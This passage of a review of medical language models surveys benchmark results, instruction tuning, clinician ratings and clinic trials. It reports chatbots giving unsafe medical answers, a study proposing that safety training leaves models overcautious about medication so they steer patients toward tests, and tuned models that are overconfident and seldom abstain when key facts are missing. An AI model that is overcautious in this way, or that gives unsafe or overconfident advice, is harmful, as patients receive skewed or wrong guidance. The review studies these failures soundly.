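| Smoking status from patient records | 22.1 | 42.3 | 60.6 |
| **Question answering** | | | |
| BioASQ | 91.0 | 92.0 | 73.4 |
| MedMCQA | 48.9 | 56.4 | 38.2 |
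| SciQ, school science | 90.1 | 93.5 | 74.2 |
| Evidence Inference, trial results | 66.5 | 94.2 | 65.5 |
| **Relation extraction** | | | |
| GAD, genes and diseases | 51.1 | 57.9 | 79.8 |
| **Whether a statement follows** | | | |
| SciTail | 93.5 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| MedNLI | 77.0 | 79.2 | 83.8 |
| **Named entities** | | | |
| BC5CDR | 92.1 | 93.1 | 97.7 |
| NCBI-Disease | 91.0 | 92.3 | 98.7 |

With exemplars, ChatGPT beat PubMedBERT by 18 to 19 points on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, Alpaca's score of 94.2 is probably an error, because it scored 32.5 without exemplars and no other model exceeded 66.5. On three of the four classification tasks, the best tuned model trailed PubMedBERT by 18 to 21 points. On GAD, which asks whether a sentence links a gene to a disease, the tuned models did little better than chance.

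Exemplars improved Alpaca's performance on all 13 tasks, but Flan-UL2's on only seven. Without exemplars, Alpaca gave every text in the Hallmarks of Cancer (HoC) dataset the same label, "evading growth suppressors". Labrak and colleagues suspect that Alpaca gained most because its tuning data contained few similar instructions. This explanation fits the other evidence that exemplars can partly replace tuning on similar instructions.

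Labrak and colleagues did not test the base versions of the models, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning improved any of these scores. Their few-shot method also required a fully labeled training set, because they chose the five examples in each prompt by searching the whole set for those most similar to the test item.

### Counting words or counting names

ChatGPT's score of 91.0 on NCBI-Disease is probably close to PubMedBERT's because of how the task was scored. Labrak and colleagues had the models label each word in turn. If a 20-word sentence contains one three-word disease name, a model that misses the name entirely still labels 17 words, or 85%, correctly.

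Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, counted whole names instead. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 40.6 on the same dataset. These are some of their other results, as F1 for the first four rows and accuracy for the last two:

| Task | Earlier fine-tuned model | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, 5-shot | LLaMA 2 13B, 5-shot | LLaMA 2 13B, fine-tuned |
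|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 90.9 | 58.3 | 63.9 | 48.5 | 86.8 |
| ChemProt, chemicals and proteins | 73.4 | 32.5 | 37.6 | 9.7 | 46.1 |
| DDI, drug interactions | 79.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 | 62.2 |
| HoC | 88.8 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 18.0 | 69.6 |
| MedQA (five options) | 42.0 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 35.0 | 44.6 |
| PubMedQA | 73.4 | 62.8 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 80.4 |

The earlier models are small ones of the same type as PubMedBERT, some with elaborate extra training. GPT-4 scored higher than they did on both question sets but much lower on relation extraction.

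Answer format explains some of the failures. LLaMA 2 often began its replies with "I'm happy to help!", so Chen and colleagues probably used the tuned chat version. Even so, 102 of its zero-shot answers on HoC, about a third, did not address the request. With one example in the prompt, that number fell to zero. Format can't explain GPT-4's result on ChemProt, where Chen and colleagues found no missing or malformed answers. GPT-4 evidently kept to the allowed labels but often chose the wrong one, and five examples did little to improve its choices.

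### Llama2-MedTuned and BioBERT

When a few examples in the prompt are not enough, developers can include thousands in instruction tuning. In *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*, Rohanian and colleagues tuned the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 on about 200,000 samples to make Llama2-MedTuned. They compared it with BioBERT, a model about the size of PubMedBERT, on five entity-recognition datasets.

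| Dataset | Llama2-MedTuned, 7B | Llama2-MedTuned, 13B | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 87.2 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 83.9 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| BC2GM, genes | 76.5 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| JNLPBA, genes and cells | 82.3 | 81.3 | 80.3 |

BioBERT scored higher than Llama2-MedTuned on four of the five benchmarks, with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. Llama2-MedTuned was clearly better on MedNLI, where the 13B model scored 89.5 and a clinical version of BioBERT scored 82.4.

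The tuning data included the training portions of all these datasets. Rohanian and colleagues wrote five to ten instructions for each dataset and attached one to every labelled example. The examples and labels were the ones researchers normally use to train BioBERT, so this was ordinary supervised learning with added instructions. As with the model tuned on MedS-Ins, the scores don't measure whether this model can handle a new task, such as finding a new kind of entity, from an instruction or a few exemplars.

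The only comparison with an untuned model has the same problem, because the tuning data included MedNLI's training questions. Base Llama 2 scored 37.2 on MedNLI, close to chance, and the tuned 13B model scored about 52 points higher. On entity recognition, the base model's output was too erratic to score.

### Patient records in several languages

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test of clinical text, evaluated 95 models on 87 tasks from patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Five randomly chosen exemplars raised the overall score of 91 models. The best score rose from 44.8 without exemplars to 55.5 with them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained 7.2 points, so although exemplars harmed o1-preview's performance on medical exams, they do not harm every reasoning model on clinical text.

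DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on *BRIDGE* without exemplars, compared with 92 on US medical licensing questions. The two scores are not on the same scale, though Wu, Gu and colleagues call the gap sobering. The *BRIDGE* score averages accuracy with measures for summaries and written answers, on which even a good answer may score well below 100. Results by task type are easier to interpret. The best zero-shot scores were 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for classification, 49.4 for identifying named entities and 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes.

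Medical models with narrow training gained the most from exemplars. Meditron-70B, which was trained on extra medical text but not instruction-tuned, rose from 15.7 to 32.1. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B still scored higher without exemplars, at 39.1, although it is also newer and was pre-trained differently. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found the same for tuned models answering questions about cancer patients' records. The smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.4% at 7B, 92.7% at 32B and 94.8% at 70B.

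Training on the task can matter more than model size. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on sorting expressions in Japanese case reports into more than 100 categories, which distinguish, for example, a symptom the patient has from one the patient denies. The best zero-shot F1 was 33.7, while two fine-tuned BERT models scored about 84. Forcing the output into the correct structure changed most models' scores by about a point or less, so format was not the main problem. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, all eight models with 13B or more parameters scored between 88.2 and 91.4, higher than the BERT models.

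That lead depended on letting the models write long answers. Raising the output limit added 5 to 9 points, because a test sentence had about 35 labelled expressions and a low limit cut the list short. If the training sentences were as dense, they contained some 58,000 labels, a substantial amount of annotation. Han and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

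*Impact de l'affinage de modèles génératifs pour l'inférence en langue naturelle* (Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on two datasets, using two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In NLI4CT, the model has to determine whether a statement agrees with a report of a breast cancer trial. For instance, a report lists three patients with liver damage and one with high blood pressure, and the statement wrongly claims a tenfold difference. In NLI4PR, the model has to determine whether a patient is eligible for a trial. The few-shot prompts had two examples, one for each answer. Scores are F1, averaged over the two answers.

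| Dataset and model | Zero-shot, worst wording | Zero-shot, best wording | Two exemplars | Fine-tuned, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT, Qwen | 62.9 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| NLI4CT, Phi-4 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| NLI4PR, Qwen | 51.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 76.3 |
| NLI4PR, Phi-4 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning scored highest in every row, but its lead was small for Phi-4. On NLI4CT, fine-tuned Phi-4 correctly answered 56 questions that the few-shot version got wrong, but missed 43 that the few-shot version got right. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the two versions were equally accurate.

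The exemplars behind those NLI4CT scores also required little labelling. Kebdi and colleagues chose one example of each answer for every combination of two question types and four report sections, which implies 16 labelled examples, compared with 1,700 in the training set for fine-tuning.

The paper concludes that few-shot prompting is clearly less effective for patient matching. However, its few-shot prompt seems to have added exemplars to the standard wording, which scored worst for both models. The few-shot prompt scored 14.1 points higher than that wording alone for Qwen and 8.0 points higher for Phi-4. Asking directly whether the patient was eligible, with no exemplars, raised Phi-4's score by 13.2 points. Adding exemplars to that question might have closed most of the gap.

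### The wording of instructions

Clinicians who write instructions for a model usually have no labelled test set to show them whether another wording would work better. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi et al., 2024) measured how much the wording affects performance. Twelve doctors, nurses and other medical professionals each wrote instructions for 16 tasks on clinical notes, such as finding drug names or predicting death in hospital. The study then ran seven tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on each instruction, without exemplars.

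The measure for classification was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best and worst instructions for the same task differed by up to 0.6 in AUROC for classification and up to 0.4 in F1 for extraction. Chance would produce some difference among 12 instructions, especially on tasks with only 86 patients, but not one that large. People with previous experience of language models did not reliably write better instructions.

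Medical tuning did not stop performance from depending on how the instruction was worded. At extraction, Clinical Camel beat its general counterpart with the best instruction but did much worse than it with the worst. Wording also changed how accuracy differed between groups. One model's AUROC for predicting death was up to 0.35 lower for non-white patients than for white patients, but the test had only 49 non-white patients, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

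Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested no base models. *POSIX* (2024), a general-domain study that did, found that tuned versions were mostly less sensitive than base versions to changes in the template of an exam question, but tended to be more sensitive to other changes, including rewording. General instruction tuning therefore doesn't reliably make a model robust to prompt changes. Training on the task itself may help more. In Kebdi and colleagues' patient-matching test, the gap between Qwen's highest and lowest scores across three wordings fell from 19.5 points before fine-tuning to 4.1 points after.

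Newer models' answers vary less between versions of a prompt. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical images with text. In one setting, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave nearly the same answers across prompt versions, with agreement scores of 0.96 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Weaker open models still changed their answers a great deal.

### With ten patients and with hundreds

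Few-shot prompting is most valuable when there are almost no labels. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both instruction-tuned, the records of 10, 20 or 50 patients in the prompt and asked them to predict another patient's outcome. The records were rows of measurements rather than clinical notes. The outcomes were death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. All three datasets were published after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised them.

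With 10 patients, both language models had a significantly higher AUROC than all five conventional methods on every dataset, and they did about as well as those methods did with 50. With 20 patients, both language models were significantly better than all five methods only on the sepsis and stomach cancer datasets. In the printed sepsis prompt, only one of the 10 patients died, so a conventional method would have to learn what predicts death from a single case.

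Two results suggest that the language models relied mainly on medical knowledge from pre-training. Their advantage disappeared when Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of measurements with codes and the outcomes with 0 and 1. The models' performance also varied much less with the choice of example patients. The smallest prompt had 10 patients, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the examples added to that knowledge.

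The models' probabilities bunched near 0 and 1 and needed correction before use as estimates of risk. Bigan and Dufour work for the company TinyPred, so an independent replication would be useful.

Fine-tuning becomes a serious option with a few hundred labeled examples. *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 examples was enough for small models to beat much larger ones on a clinical classification task, and about 300 were enough to match them on entity recognition. The larger models had no examples in their prompts, however, so beating a good few-shot prompt may take more training data.

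The prompt can also hold more examples. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), going from three to five did not help on text about substance use. But in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 on names in news articles rose from 69.1 with five examples to 90.5 with 500, compared with 87.9 for a fine-tuned BERT. If clinical notes behave similarly, a hospital with hundreds of labelled notes could either put them in the prompt or fine-tune a model on them, and would have enough to hold some back and measure which works better. A hospital with only ten would have to rely much more on what the model learned in training, and could hardly check whether that is right for its own patients.

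## Human ratings and trials of medical advice

Scores on exams and clinical notes don't show whether a model's written reply to a patient is complete and safe, or whether people who read it make better decisions. To find out, researchers have asked clinicians to rate written answers and, more recently, run trials with patients and clinic staff. In the best-known rating study, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters wrote much worse answers than clinicians, and further training on 65 expert-written examples closed most of the gap. Newer models write better answers, but better answers have not reliably led to better decisions or health. Hardly any of this research includes an untuned model, so it provides little evidence of how much instruction tuning contributes.

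### Clinicians' ratings of 140 answers

Singhal and colleagues chose 140 questions of the kind the public asks, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" They took 100 from common search-engine queries, 20 from questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 from a set about medicines. One panel of clinicians answered the questions, as did Flan-PaLM 540B and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM with further medical training.

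Nine other clinicians, from the US, the UK and India, rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer had one clinician rater. Five people in India with no medical background judged whether the answers were helpful and addressed the question. These are the results, in per cent of answers:

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
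| Potentially harmful | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Omits important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Contains information wrong for some group of patients | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Helpful (lay raters) | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |
| Addresses the question (lay raters) | 90.8 | 94.4 | 95.9 |

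Flan-PaLM had set a record on MedQA, but clinicians judged nearly a third of its written answers potentially harmful. In the preprint's breakdown by severity, raters thought 11.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to death or severe harm, compared with 1.1% of the clinicians' answers.

Singhal and colleagues concluded that "generic instruction tuning on its own was not sufficient", and that scale alone wasn't either. Flan-PaLM had both general instruction tuning and 540 billion parameters, so the ratings show that the combination fell short. They can't show how much each contributed, because the study had no ratings of untuned PaLM or of a smaller Flan-PaLM. Untuned PaLM might have done far worse, which would mean that general tuning helped a great deal but not enough.

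### Instruction prompt tuning

Singhal and colleagues saw these gaps even when they gave Flan-PaLM few-shot prompts. Retraining all its weights would have taken a lot of computation, and they had few expert-written answers to train on. They therefore used instruction prompt tuning, which learns a short sequence of vectors to put before the written prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

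They first asked five clinicians in the US and UK to answer questions sampled from the same three sources, excluding the 140 test questions. The clinicians dropped questions they could not answer ideally, for instance because nobody knows the answer. This left 65 examples according to the journal version, or 40 according to the preprint.

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, which in PaLM has 18,432 numbers. Singhal and colleagues added 100 vectors at the start of the input, filled with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. These "soft prompt" vectors take up the same space as 100 tokens but don't have to correspond to any words. An ordinary written prompt followed, with instructions, exemplars or both, and then the question.

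Training used much the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning, but it adjusted only the 100 vectors to make the clinicians' answers more probable. This meant learning about 1.84 million numbers (100 × 18,432), roughly one for every 293,000 weights in the model. Singhal and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 32 examples each, or about 100 passes over 65 examples. They tried several training settings and had a clinician rank the resulting models' answers to questions not used in training, because they doubted that an automatic score would match human judgement.

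Instruction prompt tuning is another way to use a small number of examples. It can use all 65, while a few-shot prompt for these questions typically held five. But Singhal and colleagues don't report a comparison with the strongest simple alternatives, such as a longer prompt with more of the clinicians' answers, or an explicit instruction to write complete and cautious answers.

### What the examples changed

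Treating the two models' ratings as independent, the improvements in consensus, harm and omissions are each more than five standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain them. The rise in incorrect content, from 16.1% to 18.7%, is only 0.6 standard errors and may be due to chance. Even after the extra training, Med-PaLM's rate was still far above the clinicians' 1.4%. In the preprint's breakdown, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained errors of great clinical significance.

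Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but give more opportunities for mistakes. This would explain why omissions fell by two-thirds but errors did not. It also makes the low harm rating a little surprising, though raters may well judge a thorough answer safer overall even if it contains a mistake.

Sixty-five answers can't have taught the model much medicine, but correct recall rose from 76.3% to 95.4%. Most of the knowledge must therefore already have been in Flan-PaLM but left out of its answers. In the experiments on exam questions and conversation, a little practice or a few good exemplars also brought out knowledge from pre-training.

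The gain did not extend to exams. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues applied the same method to Flan-PaLM with multiple-choice questions and clinician-written exemplars. The model scored 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% without the extra training, a difference of about five questions. Clinicians rated a separate model, Med-PaLM, and the study doesn't give its exam score. Still, the method greatly improved written advice while leaving exam accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that exam accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of advice.

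Only one clinician rated each answer, so a harsh or lenient rater could shift the results, and agreement between clinicians cannot be measured. The harm scale came from a system for reporting incidents in healthcare, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may not be valid for judging text. All the questions were in English. Med-PaLM and clinicians had similar harm ratings (5.9% and 5.7%), but with 140 questions the true difference could be about five points in either direction, so the ratings do not establish that the two are equally safe.

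### Ratings of newer models

Later chatbots have gone through far more tuning than Flan-PaLM, but clinicians still find some of their answers unsafe. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team asked four public chatbots 222 primary care questions and reviewed all 888 answers. They judged 21.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude problematic, compared with 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama 3 70B. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

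All four models are tuned, so the study can't measure the effect of tuning. But the difference between Claude and Llama is about five standard errors, which shows how much two tuned models can differ. That difference could come from tuning, pre-training or model size. The versions tested are out of date, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Answers on a narrow topic can be much more reliable. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 915 participants who had never been screened. Two clinicians each checked 50 of the AI-written messages and found all 100 accurate and appropriate. With no errors in 100 messages, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%. Only one clinician rated each message, as in the Med-PaLM study.

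HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a larger effort to standardise such ratings. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and another model checks which criteria a reply meets. For example, a conversation might have criteria worth 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about current medicines and −8 for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that meets the first and third scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. OpenAI reported 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, an early reasoning model. All three are tuned models that differ in many other ways, so these scores can't separate the effect of tuning from that of scale.

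OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which tests tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives these overall scores:

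| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* also reports that the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. But it deliberately chose examples that were difficult for its own models, which probably lowered their scores more than the physicians'. Criteria that reward every relevant point may favour a model that writes at length over a doctor who writes only what a colleague needs.

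The model that Becker's Physician Leadership calls "base GPT-5.4" is the usual tuned chat model, not a base model in the sense used here, so instruction tuning doesn't explain the 10.9-point gap between the first two rows. The gap seems to come from the clinical workspace that OpenAI built around GPT-5.4, and it is much larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

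Good answers help only if people can get them and act on them. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked.

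When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The models' knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right one of a model's suggestions. All three models were tuned for conversation, so the study can't show whether tuning helped, only that this kind of tuning, at least in the models of 2024, was not enough to make ordinary people better at these decisions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and might have described real ones more fully.

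A chatbot can get missing details by asking for them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 US adults. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances than the chatbot's. Safety was similarly high in all three groups. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

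This is good evidence that a structured conversation can help, although people who feel prepared don't necessarily receive better care. The study varied the agent's design, so it doesn't provide evidence about instruction tuning. As with ChatGPT for Clinicians, developers improved the result by changing the system around the model.

User studies that vary the training itself are rare. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) had 45 young caregivers talk to Google's Gemma-3-27B and another 45 talk to a version with further fine-tuning. They rated the conversation from 1 to 10 and its tone from 1 to 5, and judged the balance between practical advice and emotional support. The first version was almost certainly already tuned for conversation, though the paper calls it the "base model", so the comparison isolates the effect of specialised training on top of general tuning. If ratings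 out of ten typically vary by about two points, which is a guess, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of more than a point.

Training may also influence the kind of advice people receive. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment where a hospital encouraged patients to use a chatbot before their appointments, and linked this to records of the prescriptions and tests that followed. The paper proposes that safety training makes models cautious about medication, so patients arrive with advice that favours tests over drugs. This is plausible, since recommending a drug can do obvious harm, while suggesting a blood test seldom does. Confirming it would require a version of the same model without the safety training. Exams and harm ratings of single answers would probably miss this bias, because each recommendation could be reasonable by itself.

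### Trials in clinics

Clinic studies come closest to medical use, and the earliest ones mainly test whether the system works at all. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms, before urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. Of the 114 patients who went on to the chat stage, 100 completed it. Five dropped out because of system failures, and two were excluded for reasons the chat revealed, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. The clinic had scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits in that period, and 55% of the participants rated their own health literacy as high, so their experience may not be typical.

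Two studies in Kenya measured how clinicians performed with help from a model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's older software gave rule-based reminders that helped staff follow particular guidelines but covered few conditions. The new tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the record of a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

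Reducing errors on paper does not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured health outcomes in 16 Kenyan facilities. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without a language model. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

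Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but failure was so rare that there were fewer than 200 cases to compare, too few to rule out a useful benefit. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model.

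These Kenyan studies compared having a model with not having one, so any effect is that of the whole system, including its pre-training, its tuning and the software that delivers its advice. It would be hard to justify running such a trial with an untuned model when a tuned one is available. A safer test would repeat the Med-PaLM ratings on a current base model, prompted with good exemplars, and on its tuned version.

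### Confidence before and after tuning

A clinician who can't check every answer needs to know which ones to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers often sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

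Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, and acc<sub>b</sub> and conf<sub>b</sub> are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 75 right, the gap for that group is 0.15.

In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on a subset of MMLU questions was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. The tuned model's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with less than 1 for the base model. Average exam accuracy hardly changed, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this loss of calibration. Sorensen and colleagues found the same problem in Gemma, a newer model, which tuning made far too confident in its wrong predictions.

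Those figures concern the probabilities that a model assigns to answers, which a patient using a chatbot never sees. A tuned model may still be able to express its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for several models trained with RLHF, the confidence they stated was usually better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. The tests used general knowledge and science questions, so the result may not hold for medical advice. Together, the two findings suggest that RLHF distorts a model's probabilities but preserves part of the information about uncertainty.

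### Declining to answer

Confidence is most useful when it leads a model to withhold a doubtful answer. Singhal and colleagues tested this by sampling 41 reasoned answers from Flan-PaLM for each MedQA question and counting how many agreed. When they withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. If Flan-PaLM's overall accuracy was about 67.6%, roughly half of the withheld answers would have been correct. Agreement was therefore informative, but using it meant giving up many correct answers. They did not repeat the test with PaLM, so the results can't show whether instruction tuning made the signal better or worse.

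Newer models do poorly when they have to decide for themselves whether to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for doctors and medical students. They made a second version of each question by having GPT-4.1-mini remove the fact that mattered most for the answer. They then added an option to abstain.

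People who reviewed 49 of the altered questions thought that a clinician should decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen models under review abstained on only five of those 38, or 13%, and on two of the other 11. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%, but even the upper end is low. This is worrying because the people in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important details.

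The complete AMBOSS results show how often each model abstained on 700 questions, in per cent, without exemplars or step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Complete question | Key fact removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 9.3 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 19.3 | 26.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 36.7 | 45.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 14.3 | 21.1 | 6.8 |
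| Qwen3, 0.6B | 36.6 | 36.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 15.3 | 15.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 23.7 | 31.4 | 7.7 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at abstaining, which is true of the raw rates. A better measure is the difference between the columns, which shows how much more often a model abstains when the key fact is missing, because a model that abstains at random can also have a high raw rate. Removing the fact hardly changed the smallest models' rates, while most of the larger models abstained slightly more often. Scale may help somewhat, but no model in the table raised its abstention rate by as much as ten percentage points.

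The GPT models in the study apparently never abstained on AMBOSS. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step without exemplars, removing the key fact lowered its accuracy from 82.4% to 67.4%, and it did not abstain on any question when given the option. A rate of exactly zero for four models in every setting is suspicious and could reflect an error in how the researchers recorded the answers.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. One of their two versions keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which is set on separate questions so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. For example, if four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2, the set contains the first two. They report that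 offering the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing information did. Part of that increase occurs because the extra option can itself join the set. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71.

Exemplars may help more than the paper's summary suggests. With four exemplars, Qwen3 8B abstained on 29.1% of the questions with a missing fact, up from 10.6% with none, and on only 6.0% of the complete questions. But "abstain" was the correct answer in about a quarter of the exemplars given with the incomplete questions and in none of those given with the complete ones, so the model may have copied this proportion. Using the same mixture of exemplars for both kinds of question would show whether it had learned to detect missing information.

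The paper also states that instruction tuning doesn't consistently improve abstention. Its experiments can't support this, because all the models it lists appear to be instruction-tuned. The nearest comparison is between Google's Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, which had further medical training. MedGemma answered 42.7% of the complete AMBOSS questions correctly without exemplars, compared with 33.1% for Gemma, but when the key fact was missing it abstained on only 0.4% of questions, compared with 1.4% for Gemma.
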